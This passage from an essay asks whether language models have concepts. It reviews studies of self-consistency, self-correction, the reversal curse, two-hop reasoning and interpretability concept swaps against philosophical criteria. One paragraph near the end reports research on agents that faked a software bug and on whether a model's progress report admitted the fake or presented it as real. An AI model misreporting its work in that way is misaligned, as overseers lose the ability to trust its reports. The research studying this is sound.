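A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect agreement. The models usually accepted their own examples of a concept, with an average score of 0.89, equivalent to about 94 per cent agreement on a yes/no question. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 on the "none of the above" test, which is within the margin of error of chance. In the hardest test, the models had to give a right answer with an explanation that left out a necessary step, then judge whether the explanation was incomplete. Their verdicts matched the instructions about as often as chance, with an average score of −0.08. The models may have failed to leave out a step, or failed to notice that it was missing.

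Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the models on a set of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The models that were more consistent with themselves repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores on medical exam questions. In their fitted formula, going from chance-level to perfect self-agreement multiplies the odds of repeating a mistake by about three. If a model at chance level repeated 20 per cent of the mistakes, the formula would predict about 43 per cent for a perfectly consistent one.

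The relation appears only in comparisons between models, and only ten models were tested. A given model was no more likely to repeat mistakes about the concepts it used most consistently. A tendency to approve whatever they read might also explain part of the result. In all four tests that involved explanations, the consistent answer was "yes", so a model with this tendency would score well, and it might accept a medical mistake for the same reason. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't separated this tendency from consistency.

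Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues found in *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency* (2022) that some small models answered "yes" to almost every question, so they could outscore larger models with more knowledge. To correct for this, the researchers paired every question whose right answer was "yes" with one whose right answer was "no".

For Allen's purposes, a test shouldn't reward a model just for agreeing with its first answer. The model should agree if that answer was right, but agreeing with a wrong answer means it missed the error.

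These rates may not hold for models released since, but there are signs that the underlying problem persists. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports that leading models applied familiar formulas even when a condition in the question ruled them out. In long calculations, they also broke constraints they could state correctly. But losing track of a constraint over many steps is partly a limit of performance, and people do it too.

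### Confidence in right and wrong answers

Allen's second condition requires a creature to detect some of its own sorting errors. GPT-4o seemed to recognize that its lines didn't rhyme, but only after a question drew attention to them. In a stricter test, the experimenter would ask the same neutral question after every answer, just as monkeys were allowed to bet tokens after each of theirs.

To test Allen's condition, researchers need to know whether a model's confidence is lower after wrong answers than after right ones. They often measure confidence by calibration, but a model can be perfectly calibrated without detecting any of its errors. A well-calibrated model is right 70 per cent of the time when it gives its confidence as 70 per cent. If a model gets 70 out of 100 answers right and gives its confidence as 70 per cent every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't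 help tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on a task that involved working out authors' ages, and found that their confidence was poorly matched to their accuracy. It also found that the models' explanations of their own errors did not always match their accuracy and confidence in other sessions. A model may therefore explain an error fluently without having detected it in any way that affects its later answers. This is only one unusual task, but the result is a reason not to accept a model's apology as evidence that it detected an error.

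### Second attempts without feedback

Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that language models often failed to improve their reasoning when asked to correct themselves without feedback. Some earlier successes at self-correction had depended on giving the model information about the right answers. In 2024, Tyen and colleagues found that models could repair a mistake if told where it was, but could not find it themselves.

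Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, argue that the results of self-correction depend on the task. They gave five models a second attempt at various problems, with no hint about whether the first answer was right. Some were SAT problems, in which the model has to choose true or false for each letter so that a set of statements all hold, such as "A or B", "not A or C" and "not B or not C". Finding values that work can be very hard, but checking them is easy. If A, B and C are all true, the third statement fails. If A and C are true and B is false, all three hold. Other problems were difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions.

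Stav and colleagues report how many answers went from wrong to right and from right to wrong. From these one can work out the percentage of each model's wrong answers that it put right, and the percentage of its right answers that it spoiled:

| | SAT: wrong answers put right | SAT: right answers spoiled | Multiple choice: wrong answers put right | Multiple choice: right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
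| Mistral Large | 50 | 6 | 12 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74 | 0 | 20 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68 | 1 | 11 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58 | 1 | 27 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 0 | 25 | 3 |

On the SAT problems, all five models changed wrong answers and left nearly all the right ones alone, which is good evidence that they detected errors. Gemini 3 Pro had only a 3 per cent error rate to begin with. On the multiple-choice questions, Mistral Large and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed a larger share of their right answers to wrong ones than of their wrong answers to right ones. The comparison is a little unfair to them, since any change makes a right answer wrong but only one change corrects a wrong answer. Even so, a model that often changes right answers isn't detecting errors reliably.

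Haiku also played a word game, giving clues to help a partner guess certain words. When it could revise its clues, it changed about 99 per cent of them, and its score fell. Its revisions can't have depended on whether it had found a fault.

The SAT results show a narrower ability than Allen had in mind. The question states the standard for "all these statements are true", and the model can apply it line by line. A model has no comparable written standard when it judges whether a Reddit post shows cynicism, which is closer to the problem of telling a tree from a bush.

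*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. It suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder to find. The figures from Stav and colleagues don't clearly show the same pattern. Gemini 3 Pro was by far the most accurate model on the multiple-choice questions, yet it repaired a larger share of its errors than three of the other four models did.

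### A mistake that seems to come from somebody else

Models do better at judging answers they didn't write. According to *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, answered 16 per cent of a set of questions correctly, but its verdicts on answers matched those of a much stronger model 95 per cent of the time. This agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the answers were wrong, because a model that rejected every answer would also do well if most of them were wrong.

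Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested whether a model's ability to catch an error depends on the error's apparent source. The software that runs a model labels each part of a conversation by source, such as the user, a tool or the model's own earlier thoughts. The researchers planted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in text labelled as the model's own reasoning and asked the model to check the work. In other trials, they presented exactly the same text as a message from the user, the output of a calculator or an entry in a memory file.

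Llama-3.3-70B pointed out none of the planted arithmetic mistakes when they appeared only in its own reasoning, but 87 per cent when they also appeared in the memory file. GPT-4o's rate rose from 40 to 90 per cent with a message from the user. The improvement was statistically significant in ten of twelve combinations of model and subject, each tested on 30 problems.

Chen, Su and colleagues conclude that the models fail largely because of the label, not because they lack the ability. Their conclusion about ability is fair, but a separate experiment with unlabelled brackets showed that part of the effect came from setting the false step apart from the surrounding text. The models also hadn't made these mistakes themselves.

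Models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the false step, so changing the label led them to point out more errors but did not make their final answers more accurate. As with the pigeon that stops pecking when a blurred bush becomes sharp, correcting course without comment doesn't show that the model registered the earlier step as wrong. Explicitly rejecting the mistake is better evidence, but a model that does so only when the mistake seems to be someone else's hasn't detected an error of its own.

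### Changing course in the middle of an answer

Developers now train many models to write out long reasoning before they answer. These models often stop, write something like "wait" and try another approach, which researchers call backtracking. This is the closest a language model comes to the person who corrects himself as he walks towards the bush, because nobody has asked the model to check its reasoning.

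Two of the models that Chen, Su and colleagues tested had this kind of training. Without any change of label, gpt-oss-20B pointed out 77 per cent of the planted arithmetic mistakes and Qwen3-30B 53 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for an older Qwen model. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite pointed out 67 per cent in the same condition, and the models differed in many other ways, so the training may not explain the difference. Tsui found in 2025 that adding the word "Wait" to a prompt made models correct themselves more. Tsui thought models usually fail to correct themselves because the text that developers use to teach them to follow instructions contains too few self-corrections.

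If one word makes such a difference, the models may have been able to correct themselves all along but rarely did so. Alternatively, the word itself may prompt the backtracking. In ordinary writing, "wait" usually comes before a change of mind, so a model that has just written it will tend to backtrack whether or not there was a mistake. A researcher could test this by comparing how often a model backtracks after wrong steps and after right ones. Only a higher rate after wrong steps would be evidence that the model detects errors.

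Longer reasoning doesn't always help. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) studied small models and found that, past some point, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy in self-correction too. This may be because harder problems lead to both longer reasoning and more errors. But a model that keeps reconsidering can also abandon a right answer, as Haiku did.

### Rival explanations for a model's doubts

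Hampton listed ways a monkey could decline a hard trial without monitoring its own mind, and each has a counterpart in language models.

A monkey may learn that a certain kind of picture seldom brings a reward. Similarly, a model may express doubt about long multiplications because its training text often describes them as hard, without detecting anything about its own answer. Models are easier to test here because a researcher can ask one the same question many times in separate conversations. If the model is less confident after its wrong answers than after its correct ones, the wording of the question can't explain the difference.

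The second rival explanation is that the animal judges whether it is right from its own behaviour, such as hesitation. A model that writes out its reasoning can likewise use the length of that text, or the number of times it changed course, as a sign that its answer is doubtful. An outsider could use the same signs, so the researcher can give the reasoning to a different model and ask how likely the answer is to be right. If the second model judges this as well as the first, the first model's confidence may come from reading its own text as an outsider would.

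When "I don't know" is one of the options, it competes with the other responses, so a model may choose it because no other option is especially likely. The dolphin may have pressed the third paddle for the same reason. Responses also compete when confidence is measured by the probability of an answer. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) notes that several correct responses compete for the model's probability, and several wordings of one answer do too. Asking the model about its confidence after it has answered avoids both problems.

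The habit of saying "yes" isn't on Hampton's list, but it has a parallel in the pigeons that responded "same" to everything when the displays became small. Missing rewards have no counterpart while someone is using a model, as long as nobody tells it whether its answers were right, so they can't explain why it changes a wrong answer in such a conversation.

### Whether a fixed model can learn from a mistake

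Allen's third condition is that the creature learns to sort better because it detected its errors. A released model might seem unable to meet this condition, since ordinary use doesn't change its connections.

But a model's replies also depend on the earlier conversation, so a mistake it catches early can affect how it sorts things later. Allen doesn't say how long an improvement has to last. A person whose memories vanished every night could still learn to tell elms from beeches during an afternoon. If we count the model and its conversation together as the learner, a fixed model can meet Allen's condition in principle.

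The experiments on second attempts don't show that models learn from errors they detect, because the models retry the same problem, and correcting one answer isn't the same as getting better at sorting. A researcher could test this with norps, the invented category of containers that can't be closed again once opened. One copy of a model would sort twenty containers, review its answers without feedback, and sort twenty new ones. A second copy would skip the review, and a third would reread the definition instead. If the first copy did best on the new containers, and only when its review had found real mistakes, it would have learned from errors it detected.

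Developers can also change the connections by training the model further. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) describes a recent shift from prompting models to correct themselves to training them to do so. It argues that earlier training of this kind did not teach models to detect and recover from a mistake in the middle of their reasoning, and it proposes a method in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

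Whether such training meets Allen's condition depends on where the error signal comes from. If the developers compare the model's answers with an answer key and reward the right ones, the signal comes from outside the model, as it does for the pigeon that gets no food for pecking at celery.

*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* uses a model's own judgements to correct its answers. The model produces answers as a generator and judges whether they are valid as a validator. It is consistent if its validator accepts exactly the answers it believes valid and its generator produces only those. For example, the model might name a soup tin, a sugar sachet and a jam jar as norps, then judge that a jam jar isn't one. Training would make it less likely to suggest a jam jar next time, and the improvement would last.

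A model can learn from training that its developers run, just as a pigeon learns in sessions that experimenters run. A more serious problem is that the validator may be wrong. If the model wrongly judged that a sugar sachet wasn't a norp, the same training would teach it to stop giving the right answer, making it more consistent but worse at sorting. The method relies on the intuition that greater consistency will improve accuracy, and the medical results are a reason to check this each time.

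To check this, the developers could grade the retrained model on new containers, using an answer key the model didn't help make. They should also retrain a second copy with the validator's verdicts shuffled among the answers. If only the first copy sorts better than before, the improvement came from the errors the model had detected.

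## Whether language models can recombine what they know

Retraining may make a model better at sorting norps, but someone who has the concept of a norp can also use it in thoughts unrelated to sorting. According to Evans's Generality Constraint, every concept must be usable beyond a single task in this way.

A language model can write a sentence about Julius Caesar's rusty umbrella, or about almost any other pairing of noun and adjective, but this doesn't show that it meets the constraint. A short program with a list of nouns and a list of adjectives could print the same combinations, and like Camp's abacus, it wouldn't be thinking any of them. The constraint concerns the abilities behind a thought, so to meet it, the model would need a single grasp of rustiness that it uses for both umbrellas and swords.

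The inferences a model draws are better evidence. If an umbrella is rusty, the rust implies that it has metal parts and has probably been wet. Umbrellas are for keeping off rain, and a rusty one may not open. If the experimenter changes the umbrella to a sword, the model should keep the conclusions about metal and damp, drop the one about rain, and expect trouble drawing the sword instead of opening it. A model that gets such changes right for many unusual pairs is using its representation of rust as a component it can combine with others.

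A model can draw inferences from facts in the prompt or from facts it stored in its connections during training. The best-known failures involve stored facts.

### Facts that worked in only one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) further trained existing models on sentences about invented people, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". They then asked the models questions such as who composed Abyssal Melodies. When the description came before the name in the training sentences, GPT-3 gave the right name about 97 per cent of the time. When the name came first, it almost never did, and the right name was no more probable than a random one.

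The same pattern appeared, more weakly, in questions about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could say who Tom Cruise's mother was, but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. Most text that mentions her is about him, so the model had rarely had to predict his name from hers.

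This doesn't strictly violate the Generality Constraint, which requires a thinker to be able to entertain a thought, not to remember that it is true. When the original sentence was in the prompt, the models could work out the reverse. People also find some things, such as the alphabet, hard to recall backwards. But someone who knows that Hawthorne composed Abyssal Melodies normally knows something about the piece as well as about the man. The models seem to have learned what to write after "Uriah Hawthorne is" without storing a fact that they could recall from either the composer's name or the title.

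Changes to training have since reduced the problem. In 2024, Golovneva and colleagues trained models on text in its normal order and again with the words reversed but names kept intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. In 2025, Lampinen and colleagues found that models also generalized better when the training data included inferences that a model had drawn with the facts in its prompt. Both methods make models more useful by supplying the missing direction. But once a model has seen a fact stated both ways, its correct answers are no longer evidence that it can reverse the fact itself.

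### Joining two known facts

To answer "What is the calling code of the birthplace of Frida Kahlo?", a model has to know that she was born in Mexico and that Mexico's code is +52, and put the two together. Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, measured how often models knew both facts but got the combined question wrong:

gap = questions with both parts right but the whole wrong / questions with both parts right

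If a model can answer both parts of 100 questions but only 60 of the whole questions, the gap is 40 per cent. GPT-3 models of every size had a gap of roughly that much. The larger models knew more facts but were no better at joining them. The gap narrowed when the models wrote out the intermediate steps, which shows that they could join the facts once they had written one of them down.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) trained models on invented facts, so that no text could contain the combined answer. This is closer to how an experimenter would withhold pairings from an animal. For example, one document might name a character's wife and another might give that woman's birthplace. When asked where the character's wife was born, the models succeeded if they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance if they had to answer at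 once. They could answer at once when one fact was invented and they had learned the other in their original training. The complete failure with two invented facts may therefore be partly due to the artificial way the models learned them.

More recent models can do some of this without writing anything down. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50 two-step prompts, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it got nearly all of them right. But a model might link webs directly to the number eight, because the two occur together in so much text about spiders, without ever representing a spider. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether it represents the spider.

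### From one bridge to many tasks

The Golden Gate Bridge pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet is the best-known internal representation of a particular thing. Following recent philosophical work, Beckmann and Queloz say that such a pattern represents the bridge only if it both influences the model's behaviour towards the bridge and helps to explain why that behaviour succeeds.

When Templeton and colleagues turned the pattern up, the model steered conversations on any subject back to the bridge. This is weak evidence of recombination, because a thinker who can recombine the idea of the bridge can apply it when it is relevant and leave it out otherwise. Even the model's claim to have towers and suspension cables may only show that turning the pattern up so far makes the model produce words about bridges.

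Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic instead exchanged one concept for another at ordinary strength. They found the concepts with a method they developed, called the Jacobian lens. A model processes text in a series of stages called layers. For each word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in which a small change to a layer's activations would, on average, make the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. The lens averages over a thousand varied texts, so each direction reflects a general tendency to use the word, not its role in one context.

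To swap France for China, the researchers measure how strongly the activations point in each direction and exchange the two strengths:

new activations = old activations + (c − f) × France direction + (f − c) × China direction

Here f and c are the strengths for France and China. If f is 5 and c is 1, the swap takes away four units of France and adds four units of China. The rest of the activations stay the same.

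The researchers made the same swap in prompts about France's capital, main language and continent, and each time the model gave the answer for China. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the model also uses the representation of France to recall the currency. The capital, language and continent are different facts, so the part of the model that looks up each one must be able to take its input from the same representation. The bee that sorts yellow flowers with one mechanism and yellow hives with another would fail such a test.

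In the full experiment, Gurnee and colleagues made 192 swaps, using four questions for each of four categories: countries, months, animals and number words. The answer that fitted the new concept became the model's first choice in 76 cases (40 per cent), and in 101 (53 per cent) when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worst. Swaps mostly failed where the original concept had been only weakly present along its lens direction. The model may represent small numbers in some other way, or may answer without representing them. The totals also don't show how often one swap changed all four answers about the same thing, which matters for the Generality Constraint.

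For the question about webs, the lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across the 50 prompts, swapping the unstated concept for another of the same kind produced the matching answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

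### Adding associations inside a model

The baboons' choices raised the question of whether an animal could pass a test by adding up two learned responses. A model might likewise answer "Paris" because a signal for France and a signal for capital cities together favour that word, without first representing a country and then looking up its capital. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of language models, considers this possibility in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited.

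He thinks it unlikely, mainly because of the order in which the swaps take effect. If a single signal for "Frenchness" produced the answer, swapping the country and swapping the answer should take effect at about the same depth in the model. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the unstated concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer. Arithmetic provides further evidence. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 represented 21, then 42 and finally 49 at successively later layers. Doubling adds 21 here but would add 30 to a sum of 30, so no fixed contribution from "× 2" could give the right answer each time.

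Nanda and two colleagues repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model that anyone can download. They confirmed several of the main findings, but not this one. Swapping the unstated concept had some effect on two-step questions, but swapping the answer always had a larger effect, so they could not show that the model used the intermediate step. Nanda attributes this to the questions, since a weaker model can answer only some of them. His team's result leaves open whether the separate steps are common to language models or depend on a model's size and training.

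Gurnee and colleagues also tested how much of the model's representation of an unstated concept the lens captures. They built the representation separately, by averaging the model's activations on different prompts that implied the concept. Only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in it lay along lens directions. Swapping that part for another concept's changed the answer to fit the new concept in 61 per cent of 90 prompts, while swapping all the rest did so in 28 per cent. That 28 per cent fell to 6 per cent when the researchers also held the lens directions at their normal values. The model therefore reaches an answer about China mainly through a small part of what it represents about China.

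### Where the shared representation stops

In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped Spanish for French in its activations:

| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
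| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

Over eight passages, the answers to the questions nearly always followed the swap, but the swap hardly affected the model's ability to write Spanish or notice a change of language. The model therefore has a representation of Spanish that it can use in several inferences, and something else that keeps it writing Spanish. This looks like the bee's two capacities for yellow, but people are similar, since a fluent speaker can finish a Spanish sentence without thinking "this is Spanish". The Generality Constraint requires the representation used in deliberate thought to be the same across thoughts, and the first four tasks are evidence that the model's is.

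Removing the lens directions also affected some tasks much more than others. At each point in the text, the researchers deleted the ten most active directions, except those for words the model was about to produce. With the heaviest deletion, the model failed almost all the two-step questions, but its scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative hardly changed. Its scores on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working, as one would expect if the written steps replace the missing representations.

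The lens can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, but not how the model combines them. This limitation matters particularly for Evans's condition. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" might produce the same list. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, and Patrick Butlin and colleagues suggest that the model may have separate representations for a dog that does something and a dog that has something done to it. If so, the swap experiments may be changing one part of a structure that nobody can yet see.

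Butlin and colleagues also doubt that the words in the lens form a single system. Some representations might be available for arithmetic and others for creative writing, with little influence on one another. The lens picks out directions that affect what the model will write, so it would find both kinds even if the model never combined them. So far, researchers have mostly swapped concepts within one category and asked familiar questions about it. A harder test would combine two concepts from distant subjects in a question that no existing text answers.

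One further experiment comes closer to testing whether something learned in one task changes behaviour in another. The researchers cut off transcripts of Haiku 4.5 at work, added a question about honesty or principles, and trained the model only on written replies to the question. Later they placed it in 27 situations in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had faked one, and asked for a progress report, with no such question added. On a scale from 0 for admitting the fake to 1 for presenting it as real, the model's average score fell from 0.25 before the training to 0.07 after it. When the researchers deleted the lens directions for 176 words connected with ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. The training had therefore changed the model's behaviour in a different task, largely through those representations. On a second test of deception, the deletion reversed only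 part of the improvement.

### Concepts as an interface

In *Concepts at the Interface*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that a human concept has two functions. Sarah Fisher illustrates them with lavender in *Distinctively Human*, a commentary on the book. Someone can reason that lavender is a purple plant, so some plants are purple, using only a label that combines freely with others. The same label also gives access to what lavender looks and smells like, how it feels to pick it, and the memories it brings back. A person deciding whether to plant some by the front door can picture it there, imagine the bees, and decide without turning any of this into premises. Shea calls such concepts "plug and play" devices because people can plug them into their systems for seeing, moving and feeling to simulate a situation.

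A concept's label is separate from the information behind it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that someone going bird hunting and someone choosing a pet bird use the same concept but draw on different information. According to Shea, human thought is so powerful because it connects a single label to varied information of this kind.

Fisher thinks that language models fail the "plug and play" requirement. They can't see, smell or pick lavender, so they can't simulate doing so. They also seem to have no long-term memory to store what they know about it, and generate each reply afresh from statistical patterns in text. She leaves open whether they can at least reason abstractly, since that depends on whether they process words in the right way.

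Her point about memory is doubtful. Nanda describes how a model processes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". When the model reaches "Jordan", it combines the two names and retrieves basketball, along with other facts such as Chicago, before it has read that the sentence is about sport. Later parts of the model select the relevant facts. The model can look up stored facts by name and use them in different ways, which is much of what we want from a memory, even though each reply is new.

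The point about the senses is stronger but needs qualifying. Some models now take images, and the bridge pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to photographs. People also keep concepts when they lose some of the systems Fisher has in mind. The encyclopedia describes patients who lack normal motor abilities but can still name a hammer and explain what it is for. So a concept doesn't need all these connections, though it is harder to say whether it needs any.

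The evidence from inside models includes one small example of an interface. Models track how many characters are in a line, which helps them predict where it will end. When Sonnet 4.5 was only continuing a passage, numbers did not appear in the lens. When the researchers asked for the first letter of the number of characters in a line, numbers did appear, and the model answered "F", which is right for any number in the forties. Information from a specialized routine had become available to general reasoning, which combined it with spelling. Shea's account also requires that a general concept can set a specialized system running. The experiment did not show this, and the Spanish passage is some evidence against it, because changing the label to "French" did not change the language the model wrote in.

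Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, replies that his account of human thought need not define what a concept is. One could reserve the word "concept" for creatures with working memory, control over attention, access to many kinds of stored information and the ability to combine it into an overall picture of a situation. Or one could require only general-purpose combination, which would include young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals. But concepts in this second sense would not give them the powerful kinds of inference that the fuller set of abilities gives people.

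He goes further and denies that free recombination has to be part of the definition. He picks out concepts by example, as the representations that people combine when they deliberate. If these turned out not to recombine freely, we would have been wrong about concepts, as people who thought whales were fish were wrong about whales, but we would still be talking about the same thing.

His reply weakens any argument that a model lacks concepts simply because it fails one condition. Recombination is still relevant, since Shea thinks that current models lack the mixed form of thinking he describes. He thinks this form of thinking helps people with the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of the countless things they know are relevant to the current problem. He allows that models might already have something similar in places. A model that has learned from text which colours are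 alike may have a representation of colour in which it could run simulations. It would then have an interface to colour without ever having seen any, though Shea leaves open whether its processing would count as a sensory simulation.

### Thinking only when prompted

Camp's condition of stimulus-independence requires a creature to use its representations on its own initiative, but a language model does nothing until it receives text. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the work at Anthropic, write that models like Claude process information only "in a reactive mode", whereas loops of activity in the brain continue without any outside stimulus. Their description of these models is close to Camp's description of the passive reactor.

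In these experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented concepts unrelated to the words it was reading or writing at the time. When told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", it copied the sentence, and the lens showed "orange" and sometimes "lemon" partway through "crookedly". When told to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, it represented nine and then seven.

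The instruction had mentioned citrus fruits, so a critic can say that the model was still reacting to a stimulus, only a slightly earlier one. The model also didn't control its representations very well. When told to ignore a concept, it represented the concept less than when told to think about it, but more than when nobody had mentioned it. Sometimes merely mentioning the concept had almost as much effect as an instruction to think about it. People also find it hard not to think of something when told not to, but the effect of a bare mention is what one would expect from a system controlled by its input.

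Planning is a better example, because the plan is the model's own. Given "The soldier marched into the night", the model represented "fight" at the start of the next line, before it needed the rhyme, and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in that representation, the model wrote about the morning light and changed the word before the rhyme to fit. The first line required a rhyme, but not "fight" in particular. In Danón's terms, this is more than responding to a sign that something is so, since no fight had occurred and nothing in the prompt indicated one. But it falls short of a chimpanzee's plan to bring a stick, because a choice of rhyme doesn't have to be true of anything.

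Dehaene and Naccache themselves give two reasons not to overstate the difference between models and the brain. A model's layers work in sequence, so depth may do some of what repeated loops do in the brain. A model also takes its own earlier words as input, which connects what it represents now with what it will produce later. If someone asks it to talk to itself, it produces a long stream of words with no further stimulus, although the request came from outside.

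The remaining difference is that a model doesn't start without a prompt, though this may not bear on whether it has concepts. Suppose an engineer set a clock to send a model the word "continue" every minute, and the model spent the day pursuing whatever it had been writing about. The clock would not give the model any new representation or any new way of combining the old ones, so a model that lacked the concept of a tree would still lack it. Camp could answer that the clock supplies only activity, whereas initiative means choosing what to think about and why. That seems right, so the useful question is whether, between such prompts, a model takes up a subject that nothing has suggested and applies to it something it learned elsewhere.
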